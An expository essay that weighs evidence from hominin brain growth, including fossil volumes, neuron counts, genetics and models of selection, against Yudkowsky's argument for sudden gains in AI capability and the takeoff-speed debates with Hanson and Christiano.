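# The Tripling of the Hominin Brain as Evidence for Sudden Gains in AI Capability

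## How hominin brains grew, and what brain size says about intelligence

Hominins are the members of the human line since it split from chimpanzees about seven million years ago. Over the last three million years, their brains roughly tripled in size but changed little in gross anatomy, and one hominin species, *Homo sapiens*, came to dominate the planet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, and others use this history to argue that AI may improve in jumps. They reason that ape and human minds differ only modestly in biology but enormously in what they can do, so modest changes to a mind can bring enormous gains in ability.

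The argument has two versions, which need different evidence. In the size version, humans have their advantage because their brains are bigger, and enlarging an ape-like brain is enough to produce human abilities. In the small-change version, a small biological change was enough, whether in size or in wiring. Yudkowsky rejects the size version. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he puts the human brain at about four times the size of the chimpanzee's and calls most of the differences between the two species "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning they lie in how the brain processes information. Evidence against the size version therefore doesn't necessarily count against his position.

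### How much the brain grew

Brain tissue does not fossilise, so anthropologists measure the volume inside the skull, which is close to that of the brain. This endocranial volume is given in millilitres or cubic centimetres, which are equal. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) collects the averages for every hominin species with a usable skull. The table gives a selection, with the chimpanzee for comparison.

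| Species | Rough dates | Mean volume (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | living | 405 | – |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million years ago | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.0–1.5 million | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million–110,000 | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000–40,000 | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Pleistocene | late Ice Age | 1,499 | 29 |
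| *Homo sapiens*, today | living | 1,330 | over 500 |

The samples are small, and the measurements have some error. For one skull from Ngawi in Java, researchers got 870 ml by measuring a cast with water displacement, and others got 959 ml using digital extraction.

Whether the brain tripled or quadrupled depends on which populations one compares. From *Australopithecus afarensis* to living people, the factor is almost exactly three. Chimpanzees have slightly smaller brains than the australopithecines had, so starting from them gives 3.3, or 3.7 if one stops at the large skulls of the Ice Age. Tattersall and colleagues get "four-fold" by starting further back, with hominins of about 350 ml. The choice of starting point matters more than the difference between three and four, because psychologists can test the abilities of chimpanzees but not those of australopithecines. Chimpanzees, however,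 are our cousins and have evolved separately for seven million years.

Some of the growth came with bigger bodies. In *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019) list female *Australopithecus africanus* at about 30 kg and female *Homo sapiens* at 57 kg, so body weight nearly doubled while brain size slightly more than tripled. They also found, after accounting for how closely the species are related, that the relation between brain and body size shifted when hominins diverged from other primates and again when humans and Neanderthals diverged from other hominins.

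### Steady growth or steps

The fossils rule out a sudden leap in hominin brain size, which would have largely explained a leap in ability. It remains unclear from the fossils how even the growth was.

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils. He averaged brain size within 100,000-year bins and compared every sufficiently long stretch of the series with what random change would produce. He found four phases, in which brain size stayed roughly constant from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million, stayed roughly constant again until about 700,000 years ago, and then grew until the end of the Ice Age. The boundaries are uncertain by several hundred thousand years in places. Weber (2023), in *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship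 to Cranial Capacity*, fitted a line with bends to 193 fossils and also found that growth sped up about 2.1 million years ago. His other bend falls at about 113,000 years ago, long after the start of Gingerich's last phase, so only the first acceleration looks robust to the choice of method.

Researchers also disagree about whether brains grew within species or when new species appeared. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, used measurements of 285 skulls and a statistical model that separates change over time within each species from differences between species. They ran the model on a thousand versions of the data to allow for uncertain family trees, dates and body weights. They found that brains grew relative to bodies within species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. Once the model accounted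 for body weight, later species had no additional advantage in brain size over earlier ones. Püschel and colleagues take these results as evidence against punctuated equilibrium, the theory that species change mostly in short bursts when new ones form.

Tattersall and colleagues argue instead that most increases came with the arrival of a new species. In Africa they find no consistent growth between about two million and 900,000 years ago, and then a much larger-brained species, *Homo heidelbergensis*, by 600,000 years ago. They allow one apparent exception on Java, where the average for *Homo erectus* rises from 917 ml at the early site of Sangiran to 1,148 ml at the late site of Ngandong. But this would not be an exception if the Ngandong people were a separate species. How species are divided is central to the dispute, because splitting one species into two turns growth within a species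 into a difference between species. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, cite work by Du and colleagues that tried both longer and shorter lists of species and still placed 64 to 88 percent of the growth within lineages. That favours Püschel's view, though growth within lineages could still have included long pauses.

The dispute matters little for the argument about AI, because brain growth per generation was tiny on either account. A rise from 450 to 1,350 cm³ over three million years, at 25 years a generation, took 120,000 generations. The average increase was about 0.0009 percent per generation, which for a brain of 450 cm³ is 0.004 cm³, less than a tenth of a drop of water. If all the growth happened in Gingerich's two growing phases, the rate is still only about 0.0023 percent. Even if we favor Tattersall's view by assuming that the whole step from the 825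 ml of *Homo ergaster*, an early African species, to the 1,227 ml of *Homo heidelbergensis* took just 10,000 years, the increase is 0.1 percent per generation, too small for a parent to notice. If there was a sudden jump, it was in abilities or their effects on the world, not in brain size.

Hominin brains could have grown far faster. Gingerich estimates that brain size typically moved up or down by 0.15 standard deviations per generation, about what biologists measure in living animal populations. The whole rise since 3.2 million years ago is about 13 standard deviations, so if every step had been upward, it would have taken fewer than a hundred generations. This is part of why Yudkowsky rejects the size version of the argument. He thinks that if enlarging an australopithecine brain had been enough to make a human, evolution would have done it much sooner. But brains use a lot of energy.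 *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) puts their share of the body's basal metabolism at about 20 percent in adults and over 65 percent at age four or five. Brains may have been unable to grow until hominins had better food, in which case their slow growth is weak evidence about what size alone could do.

### A scaled-up primate brain

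The size version depends on the human brain being essentially a big ape brain, and the best support for that comes from counting cells. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009) describes a method she developed with Roberto Lent for breaking brain tissue down into a suspension and counting its cells. This avoids having to sample tissue whose density varies widely from place to place. The new counts averaged 86 billion neurons in the human brain, compared with the 100 billion that textbooks had long given without citing a source.

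Among rodents, a brain with ten times the neurons is about 35 times as heavy, because the neurons themselves get larger, while among primates it is only ten or eleven times as heavy. In a later chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel calculates that a rodent brain of human weight, 1.5 kg, would hold only 12 billion neurons, whereas the human brain holds as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. The human brain's proportion of neurons to other cells, and its division of neurons between the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum, also fit the pattern of other species. She therefore describes it as a scaled-up primate brain.

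The same chapter gives chimpanzees 28 billion neurons, australopithecines 27 to 35 billion and *Homo erectus* 62 billion. She and a colleague predicted these numbers from brain size using the primate rule, so the threefold gap in neurons between chimpanzees and humans mostly restates the threefold gap in brain size and should not count as separate evidence. The human figure is also disputed. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the data allow anything from 61 to 99 billion, while Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the original estimate. Even Goriely's lowest value is more than twice the chimpanzee prediction.

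An elephant has about 251 billion neurons, nearly three times as many as a person, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* (2015). This contradicts *In the Light of Evolution*, which states that humans have the most neurons of any animal. Only 5.6 billion of the elephant's neurons are in the cortex, so an explanation of human ability by neuron number has to rely on cortical neurons. The human lead over the chimpanzee is smaller in the cortex than in the whole brain. *The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* (2024) gives 16.3 billion cortical neurons for humans, about twice as many as the chimpanzee's 8 billion or so.

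A cell count also leaves out how the cells connect, which changes as primate cortices get larger. Herculano-Houzel estimates that the number of cortical neurons with long-range connections grows as the total number of cortical neurons raised to the power 0.841. Doubling the total therefore adds only 79 percent more neurons with long-range connections, and the larger cortex relies more on local circuits. Because enlargement alone changes the wiring somewhat, "size" and "algorithms" are less distinct than they appear in the two versions of the argument.

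Genetics shows more directly what changed, and it provides some of the best evidence for the small-change version. ARHGAP11B, a gene only humans have, arose about five million years ago when an older gene was partially copied, according to *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes* (2025). When researchers made the gene highly active in mouse embryos, the normally smooth mouse cortex folded, and marmoset fetuses that carried the gene developed folds too. Another family of genes, NOTCH2NL, acts on progenitors, the cells that divide to produce neurons. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (2024) reports that when experimenters removed two of these genes from organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in a dish, the progenitors turned into neurons before they had multiplied enough.

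Each early round of cell division can double the number of progenitor cells, so about 1.6 extra rounds could triple it. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* therefore suggests that small variations in gene regulation, which prolong growth before birth, may account for much of the brain's size.

There are reasons to be careful with the famous genes, though. *The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* points out that chimpanzees have nearly five times as many cortical neurons as macaques, without any human-specific gene. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (2026) finds that NOTCH2NL most likely multiplied independently in chimpanzees and gorillas. There is also no single gene to point to. More than twenty human-specific genes are especially active in human cortical progenitors, and at least one other, SRGAP2C,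 changes the brain's wiring by slowing the maturation of synapses, the junctions between neurons, and increasing their density. Proponents of the small-change version have never really explained how many such changes still add up to a "small" one.

Anatomists have also looked for changes in the brain's layout. The modern human brain is rounder than that of a chimpanzee or a Neanderthal. According to Mahon, it reached its present shape between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, long after it reached its present size. It remains unclear how the rounder shape affects thinking, if it does at all.

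The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is more disputed because of its role in planning and abstract thought. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* (2014) repeats the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann's old figures, which give it nearly 30 percent of the neocortex (the layered outer part of the brain) in humans and 17 percent in chimpanzees. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, an account of a study that Herculano-Houzel directed, reports instead that the region has the same share of neurons and of volume in humans as in other primates. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as enlarged. Brodmann's figures put the share at about a tenth in small monkeys, so it may simply rise with brain size in primates. Mahon's review reaches a similar conclusion, finding the human frontal lobe no bigger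 than one would expect in a great ape with a brain our size. The prefrontal cortex is therefore a poor place to look for the decisive change, and its ordinariness mildly favours the size version.

### Whether bigger meant cleverer

Herculano-Houzel cites a meta-analysis by Deaner and colleagues in which absolute brain size was the best predictor of how non-human primate species perform on cognitive tests, better than brain size relative to the body. Gorillas outperform capuchin monkeys, for instance, though capuchins have much larger brains relative to their body weight. The rule fails outside the primates, since cows and chimpanzees both have brains of about 400 g. Even among primates, *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) describes the evidence that neuron number drives cognition as ambiguous. Still, someone who argues from brain size can fairly expect the primate with the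 largest brain to be the most intelligent.

The fossil record supports that view less well. Stone tools appear as early as 3.3 million years ago, and Weber notes that they precede any sign of brain growth by hundreds of thousands of years. Their makers had roughly ape-sized brains but did something that Tattersall and colleagues think living great apes cannot do. *Homo floresiensis* is a more striking case. It stood about a metre tall, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until some 50,000 years ago, and had a brain of about 430 cm³, smaller than the average australopithecine's. Mahon credits it with sophisticated tools and perhaps the ability to navigate.

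How much this weakens the size version of the argument depends partly on ancestry. Weber attributes the small size of *Homo floresiensis* to island dwarfing, and a dwarfed descendant of *Homo erectus* could have kept circuits that first evolved in a brain twice as large. Tattersall and colleagues think its lineage had probably always had a small brain for its body, in which case the circuits never needed a large one. On either account, its toolmaking depended on how its brain was organised. However, the estimate of its brain volume rests on one skull, and toolmaking is far from everything humans do. The fossils show that some hominin abilities didn't require a large brain, but they leave open whether a threefold enlargement was enough to produce the rest.

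*Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had a brain of 465 to 610 cm³ as recently as 300,000 years ago, when much larger-brained hominins already existed. Weber notes that no tool industry is associated with its bones, so we can infer little from them about its ability. But such a small brain at so late a date undermines any idea that hominin brains were bound to grow.

Neanderthal brains averaged 1,415 ml, more than those of living people and a little less than those of Ice Age *Homo sapiens*. If ability depended on size alone, the two species should have been about equally able. Anyone who believes they were can keep the size version, but must find another explanation for why only *Homo sapiens* survived. Tattersall and colleagues believe instead that *Homo sapiens* came to think in a new, symbolic way, which must then have had a cause other than brain volume. They add that our brains have since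 shrunk by about 11 percent, from 1,499 to 1,330 ml, during the period in which humans took over the planet. Their explanation, that symbolic thought needs less tissue, is a guess, but the shrinkage itself is a problem for any view that ties ability closely to size.

Only studies of living people directly measure both brain size and test scores within one species. Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 from a 2005 study by McDaniel and warns that childhood nutrition and disease could produce part of it. Later estimates are lower, with Pietschnig and colleagues finding 0.24 in 2015 after pooling 88 studies, and Nave and colleagues finding 0.19 in 2019 among more than 13,000 British adults. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in scores associated with brain size, which is at most 9 percent and perhaps under 4 percent.

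The evidence doesn't justify extrapolating this far, but suppose the whole correlation is causal and holds over the 13 standard deviations by which hominin brains grew. A correlation of 0.3 would then predict a gain of about four standard deviations in test score, or 60 IQ points, and a correlation of 0.19 would predict 38 points. Those are big differences among humans, but even people who score 60 points below average usually learn to speak, which no chimpanzee does.

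The same difficulty is greater with neuron counts. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) compares three studies, each of which found some people with about twice as many cortical neurons as others. The lowest count was 7.2 billion, no higher than the estimate for a chimpanzee. Some of that spread is surely measurement error, since the studies' averages also differ. But if even half of the spread is real, some people who talk, read and hold jobs do not have many more cortical neurons than an ape.

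## How Yudkowsky reasons from brain growth to large returns on intelligence

Yudkowsky thinks the growth of the hominin brain is indirect evidence about AI, even though brain size explains so little by itself. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so hominins that grew more of it must have gained something in return. He argues from this that the returns on intelligence were substantial and did not fall off steeply as hominins became cleverer.

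### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky made an early version of the argument in late 2008, when he and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog how quickly an AI could improve itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts. Hanson estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 percent.

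Yudkowsky's post "Surprised by Brains" is a dialogue between two observers who know the history of the universe but have never seen an intelligence. The Believer predicts that humans will design complex machines about a thousand times faster than natural selection does. The Skeptic objects that bigger brains must bring diminishing returns. When the Believer asks why brains have kept growing in that case, the Skeptic answers that it's "probably just sexual selection." The Skeptic also argues that chimpanzees, who share 95 percent of their genome with hominins, should be 95 percent as good at trading ideas, which sounds sensible but which the reader knows is wrong.

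The Believer can only guess at why it is wrong. In the next day's post, Yudkowsky suggests a cascade in which modelling other minds led to modelling one's own, then to language, politics and stronger selection for outwitting rivals. He writes that each improvement put another within reach, so hominins "fell up the stairs" without natural selection itself speeding up.

Hanson did not dispute that better brains had benefited hominins. He replied that genes hardly ever cross between species, so chimpanzees could not copy the hominins' improvements. Among humans, innovations also spread by imitation and communication, which limits the lead of whoever has them first. Yudkowsky answered that people could not install an AI's improved brain algorithms in their own heads. Hanson then asked why other AIs would not acquire them. His objection concerns who would benefit from greater intelligence, rather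 than how large the benefits would be. The hominin record is a poor guide to this question because the species barrier kept chimpanzees from sharing the hominins' gains.

### What a growing brain implies

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* turns the Believer's question into an economic argument. From the fourfold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains, Yudkowsky concludes only that hominins did not need brains a hundred times larger to become human, which counts against the view that steady gains in ability always require exponentially more hardware.

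The main argument starts from how an animal's body divides energy among the brain, the immune system and other organs. If an extra unit of energy did more for survival and reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, selection would favour animals that shifted energy to the immune system. As they shifted more, each further unit would help less. A species near equilibrium should therefore get about the same benefit from the last unit of energy used by each organ.

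Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that lets the human brain do the same work on 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra neurons brought little benefit, the brain should then shrink and release the spare energy. Extra neurons might bring little benefit because the animal already outwits every deer it hunts, or because another part of the brain limits how much they improve its thinking. Hominin brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that extra tissue still substantially improved thinking and that better thinking still substantially improved fitness.

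Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more light that they spend more on it overall. On this reading, better algorithms made each unit of brain tissue more valuable, so hominins evolved more of it. When he announced the paper, Yudkowsky stressed that brain growth is evidence about these fitness returns, not a direct measure of how intelligence scales with size.

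He gives no formula, but a simple one shows how much the argument rules out. Let *E* be the energy a brain uses and *A* its efficiency, so that the amount of thinking is *A* × *E*. Let *W* be the fitness that thinking brings, and *c* the value of a unit of energy elsewhere in the body. At equilibrium, *A* × *W*′(*AE*) = *c*, where *W*′ is the fitness gained from a little more thinking. Yudkowsky's mutation multiplies *A* by 20/19. If *c* stays fixed, the result depends on the shape of *W*:

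| How fitness depends on thinking | Brain's new share of energy | Change in thinking |
|---|---|---|
| No gain above the present level | 19% | none |
| Rises with the logarithm | 20% | +5.3% |
| Rises with the square root | 21.1% | +10.8% |

The brain grows only if returns fall off less steeply than a logarithm. Under square-root returns, which also diminish, doubling the amount of thinking raises fitness by only 41 percent, but the brain still grows. The argument therefore rules out only steeply diminishing returns. That still matters because in the paper's most pessimistic scenario, the "intelligence fizzle", an AI's performance rises only with the logarithm of the work it puts in.

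However, the argument assumes that better algorithms drove the growth. If hominins instead found richer food, energy would have become less scarce and *c* would have fallen. Halving *c* would double the size of the brain even with logarithmic returns and no improvement in algorithms. If diet explains much of the threefold growth, then the growth is much weaker evidence about returns. Yudkowsky does not address this possibility in his energy argument.

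He also concedes that large heads make childbirth difficult, which could explain why nobody has a brain three times the normal size even if such a brain would be superintelligent. But some people with unusually large heads were born safely, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, so he doubts that childbirth was a hard limit. He concludes that selection for larger brains has not been strong in recent times.

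In a footnote he even allows that returns may have levelled off so much that better algorithms now make brains smaller. By his own argument, the shrinkage of human brains since the Ice Age could mean that returns began to diminish steeply at about the human level. But fitness is only a rough guide to what intelligence can achieve. Yudkowsky gives the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was less than twice the normal size and who had enormous scientific output but only one child.

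The argument also does not yield a numerical curve. Yudkowsky says that the fossil record reveals "very little quantitatively" about what a larger brain would achieve with the same algorithms. An AI developer cannot use it to predict the gain from ten times the computing power.

### Whether progress became harder

Yudkowsky also argues from the pace of hominin evolution. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last, he says, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. He anticipates the objection that these species are arbitrary markers and that the two steps may not have been equally large. But he thinks tools, campfires, throat shapes and brain sizes show that progress was steady or moderately accelerating.

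This reading of the record is loose, because nobody has a unit for measuring the intelligence of extinct hominins and Gingerich's series of brain sizes contains two long plateaus. Still, brains were growing again in the last phase of the series, so it shows no sign of a gradual slowdown.

Yudkowsky adds that if intelligence had become harder and harder to improve, other species should have had time to catch up. While hominins were evolving complex grammar, chimpanzees might have reached a simple protolanguage. He compares intelligence with poison, which millions of species use without any one of them dominating the rest. But chimpanzees would have caught up only if selection for intelligence had been about as strong in them as in hominins, and he thinks it was probably much stronger in hominins. *Homo sapiens* also had a close rival, the Neanderthals, until fairly recently.

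Stronger selection could also explain the apparent acceleration. As hominins did more with their brains, competition between them would have depended more on brains, and beneficial mutations would have spread faster even if each improved the brain no more than earlier ones had. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that selection did not speed up. By 2013 he thought selection pressure on brains had almost certainly increased, and he no longer took the acceleration as good evidence that improvements had become easier.

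That concession weakens the small-change version of the argument. If selection was much stronger, it could have produced a great deal of improvement in the last few million years, and the gap between humans and chimpanzees would then reflect many changes instead of a few with enormous effects. Yudkowsky describes this possibility as "merely linear returns" on a larger amount of selection.

He sees a limit to how much could have changed, though, because human brains "look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains". They are not the largely new organ that armchair theory might have predicted for a species that conquered the planet. He explains this by the order in which genes must spread. If gene B helps only animals that already have gene A, selection cannot favour B much until A is common, and a gene that depends on both must wait longer still. Strong selection can spread many independent improvements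 at once, but it can do little to speed up a long chain of dependent ones. The similarity to chimpanzee brains therefore makes a wholly new design unlikely, but leaves room for many small adjustments.

Population genetics also limits how far the value of each mutation can have fallen. Yudkowsky uses two standard approximations for a mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction *s* in a population of *N*:

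- Its chance of spreading to everyone is about 2*s*.
- If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations.

For a mutation with an advantage of 3 percent in a population of 500,000, ln(*N*) is about 13.12, so spreading through the population takes 2 × 13.12 / 0.03, or about 875 generations. That is about 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. The mutation also has only a 6 percent chance of spreading at all. With an advantage of 0.3 percent, the time rises to about 8,750 generations and the chance falls to 0.6 percent. So if the benefits had become small enough, the brain would have practically stopped evolving.

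This argument is evidence against a collapse in returns but not against a moderate decline. A mutation with an advantage of 1 percent takes about 2,600 generations, or 66,000 years, to spread through a population, which is well within three million years. The benefit of each improvement could therefore have fallen by two-thirds without stopping hominin evolution.

### From evolution to engineers

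Yudkowsky then uses the same formula to argue that engineers should outpace evolution. Natural selection had a head start of hundreds of millions of years, but it works slowly. In the 120,000 generations over which hominin brains tripled, only about 137 genes with a 3 percent advantage could have spread one after another, though many others could have spread at the same time. An engineer who finds a 3 percent improvement can put it into the next version of the product.

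Engineers can also reach designs that evolution almost never finds. A freely rotating wheel is efficient, but half a wheel is of little use to an animal, so selection has no gradual path towards one. Wheels have evolved only a handful of times, most notably inside the molecule that produces the cell's chemical energy. Engineers can imagine the finished wheel and work backwards. Yudkowsky concludes that any given advance in intelligence should be easier for engineers than it was for evolution.

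Every stage would not necessarily become easier by the same amount. Yudkowsky would be "astonished" if engineers took eighty years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution needed far longer for the first stage than for the second. Humans and chimpanzees also share most of their brain architecture, so he calls human intelligence the icing on a cake already present in the chimpanzee. Anyone who could build the shared architecture should therefore be able to add what is distinctively human.

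The analogy holds only if engineers build an AI whose design resembles that of the hominin brain, as Yudkowsky accepts in a footnote. If the second stage took as long as the first, he would infer that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like its mind, much as chess programs beat people without thinking as they do. An AI with a very different design might easily match some human abilities but get stuck on others that evolution added late and quickly. The formula does not help here because it measures how fast a gene spreads, not how hard a design is to discover.

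We can only observe a planet on which intelligence evolved, so its evolution may look easier than it was. Drawing on work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky compares planets to lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes ten hours or more on average. The few who succeed will have opened the locks at roughly even intervals, whether a lock usually takes ten hours or a hundred. Very improbable steps in evolution should likewise be spread across the history of life. The few million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* are too short for such a step, so he thinks this part of evolution was about as easy as it looks. A very improbable step could still have come earlier, before anything as clever as a mouse evolved.

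### Why the brain grew

The energy argument depends on brains having grown because thinking was useful. McElreath (2018) points out in *Sizing up human brain evolution* that human children grow their brains at the expense of their bodies, which leaves them smaller, more vulnerable and less productive for longer. A large benefit must have made up for this. Theories of what it was fall into ecological, social and cultural groups, and biologists have mostly tested them by looking for correlations, for instance between brain size and the size of social groups. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) object in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that such correlations do not show which caused the other. Large groups may have favoured large brains, or brains that grew for other reasons may have made large groups possible.

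Ecological theories best support Yudkowsky's argument. If brains grew because hominins had to find and process difficult food, then intelligence helped them solve real problems, and the benefit did not depend on being cleverer than their neighbours. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) gives this view some support. It models how females divide energy between brain, body and reproduction as they grow, with larger brains allowing them to learn skills that bring in more energy. In the model, human-sized brains evolved when 60 percent of the challenges were ecological, 30 percent were cooperative and 10 percent were contests between groups. More cooperation produced smaller brains, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills.

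To produce human-sized brains, the model also needs returns on learning that diminish only weakly. Returns may have diminished this slowly because skilled individuals could keep learning from others. This fits the modest conclusion that returns did not fall steeply, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that they did not diminish at all, since they diminish in every scenario. The model also weakens the link between brain growth and better algorithms, because only the mix of challenges and the returns on learning change between scenarios.

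A later version of the model seems more damaging. In the simulations in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024), adult brains evolve from about 0.6 to 1.3 kg without any direct selection for brain size or skill. Selection acts directly only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determines fertility. Brains get larger because the genes that enlarge them also tend to increase the number of follicles later in life. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call the human brain a spandrel, a by-product of selection for something else.

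The result conflicts with Yudkowsky's argument less than it seems to, because thinking still raises fertility indirectly. The model holds survival constant and makes fertility depend only on follicles, so brain size could not have been under direct selection. But larger brains bring more skill, and more skill brings more energy from food, which an individual can spend on follicles. When González-Forero counts these indirect effects, selection favours larger brains at the start of the expansion.

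At the end of the simulation, slightly smaller brains would increase fitness but do not evolve, because genes in the model affect several tissues together and cannot adjust the brain alone. This contradicts the premise that selection moves energy between organs until the last unit of energy is equally useful in each. If real genes are similarly constrained, brain size is a poor measure of how useful extra thinking was.

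It is too early to put much weight on this. The model has 26 parameters, 12 of which come from measurements, and assumes that females reproduce by cloning. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report that simulated Neanderthals reach their final brain size much too early and that the simulated brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g. They also acknowledge that direct selection for cognitive ability could be added to the model.

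Social theories could also weaken the inference in another way. If brains grew because hominins had to outwit each other, a slight advantage over a rival could bring a large reward in food, status or mates. Everyone would then need a better brain just to keep up, even if the improvement hardly helped with anything else. In the 2018 model, competition between individuals did start such arms races, but brains needed too much energy for the races to end in a stable human-sized brain. That is some evidence against a purely competitive origin, though it comes from only one model.

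Yudkowsky allows a discount for sexual selection. If everyone wants the cleverest mate, being slightly cleverer brings an outsized reward, whereas a machine working on a scientific problem gets no such reward for being slightly better. He says that to the extent this happened, we should lower our estimate of the returns that would carry over to AI, but he doesn't say by how much. The same discount should apply to other contests between hominins, including the political outwitting in his 2008 account.

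The discount could be large enough to undo the argument. Ability might rise only with the logarithm of brain tissue, as in the intelligence fizzle, while reproductive success rises exponentially with ability because the cleverest get most of the mates. Together, these relationships can produce exactly the square-root returns in the table. In that case, better algorithms would lead to a larger brain even though extra tissue added very little ability.

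Evidence from other primates suggests that sexual selection was not the usual cause of large brains. Schillaci (2006), in *Sexual Selection and the Evolution of Brain Size in Primates*, found that primates have smaller brains for their bodies in species where males compete more for mates, and that monogamous species have the largest brains relative to body size. *Explaining sex* raises the problem that ornaments normally belong to males, but women also have large brains. Supporters reply that women needed large brains to judge men's brains. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* rules out sexual selection for mate quality as the cause of brain growth in primates generally, but leaves it open as an explanation for humans alone, and the energy argument is about humans.

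## Two objections: what evolution selected for, and what culture contributed

If hominin brains grew partly because larger brains helped in winning mates or outwitting rivals, evolution was not selecting for the abilities that later put people on the Moon. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that human abilities leapt ahead only because evolution had been selecting for something else. Other critics credit most of the leap to culture, and argue that a species can gain the ability to accumulate knowledge only once.

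### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano expects a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasons that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one with almost as large an effect. Chimpanzees are an awkward case for this view, since their biology differs only modestly from ours but they have almost none of our effect on the world. Christiano considers this comparison the best argument for a fast takeoff, though still a weak one.

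Christiano attributes the gap to the fact that evolution never selected chimpanzees for technology, science or accumulating culture. These abilities overlap only partly with what a chimpanzee needs, so a simple change might improve them greatly. Selection also favours whatever helps an individual leave offspring now, and an individual gains little by passing on knowledge, even if groups that do so eventually dominate. AI developers, by contrast, want systems to be useful at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more steadily. He thinks an AI at the chimpanzee's stage would look nothing like a chimpanzee, because its developers would already have trained it to be useful.

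Christiano adds that the probability of this explanation limits how strongly the human case can support jumpy improvement. Let *q* be its probability before we look at the record, and suppose that, if true, it makes a leap like ours certain even when intelligence normally improves smoothly. The leap then has a probability of at least *q* if improvement is smooth and at most 1 if it is jumpy. Observing the leap can therefore raise the odds of jumpiness by a factor of at most 1/*q*. If *q* is one third, someone who starts out 20 percent confident in jumps can become at most 43 percent confident. If *q* is 5 percent, the limit is 83 percent.

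Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the argument online that September. Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away awkward data often deserve a low prior probability. He accepted that evolution did not select for general intelligence, but thought this didn't weaken his argument. He argued that natural selection works by adding genes, and that it added fairly few after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other hominins could also design nuclear plants. He concluded that some small changes to a mind must have very wide effects, whatever selection favored.

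This answers anyone who thinks such changes are impossible, but Christiano's argument requires only that developers find many useful, more limited systems first. Yudkowsky concedes part of this, since he expects the path to generality to look somewhat different when people aim for it, and finds it plausible that the first general AI will be less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain. But he denies that the systems built along the way must transform the economy. His premise about genes is less certain than he suggests, because his 2013 paper allows that strong selection may have produced many improvements in the human line.

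Christiano replies that if human researchers take a year to double the capability of AI, an AI that does the research itself should overtake them when it also takes about a year, rather than ten seconds. He says cultural evolution likewise overtook genetic evolution when the two were equally fast. Progress could still be quick afterward. Once AI has made research twice as fast, he suggests, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to one year.

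Yudkowsky asks when exactly hominin intelligence was as fast as evolution, and doubts that anyone can measure AI progress this way. He also points out that a smooth change in a feedback loop can have abrupt effects. If each neutron in a nuclear pile produces 0.999 new ones on average, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value after 10,000 rounds. If each produces 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold.

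But this example doesn't refute Christiano. Just above the threshold, the neutrons increase by only 0.1 percent per round, so the speed of the explosion depends on how long a round takes. His rejoinder gives a reason to think a jump from human speed to ten-second doublings is unlikely, but it leaves open how fast progress accelerates afterwards. He also makes an exception for the case where people refuse to use capable AI for AI research and then change their minds, in which he thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance overall.

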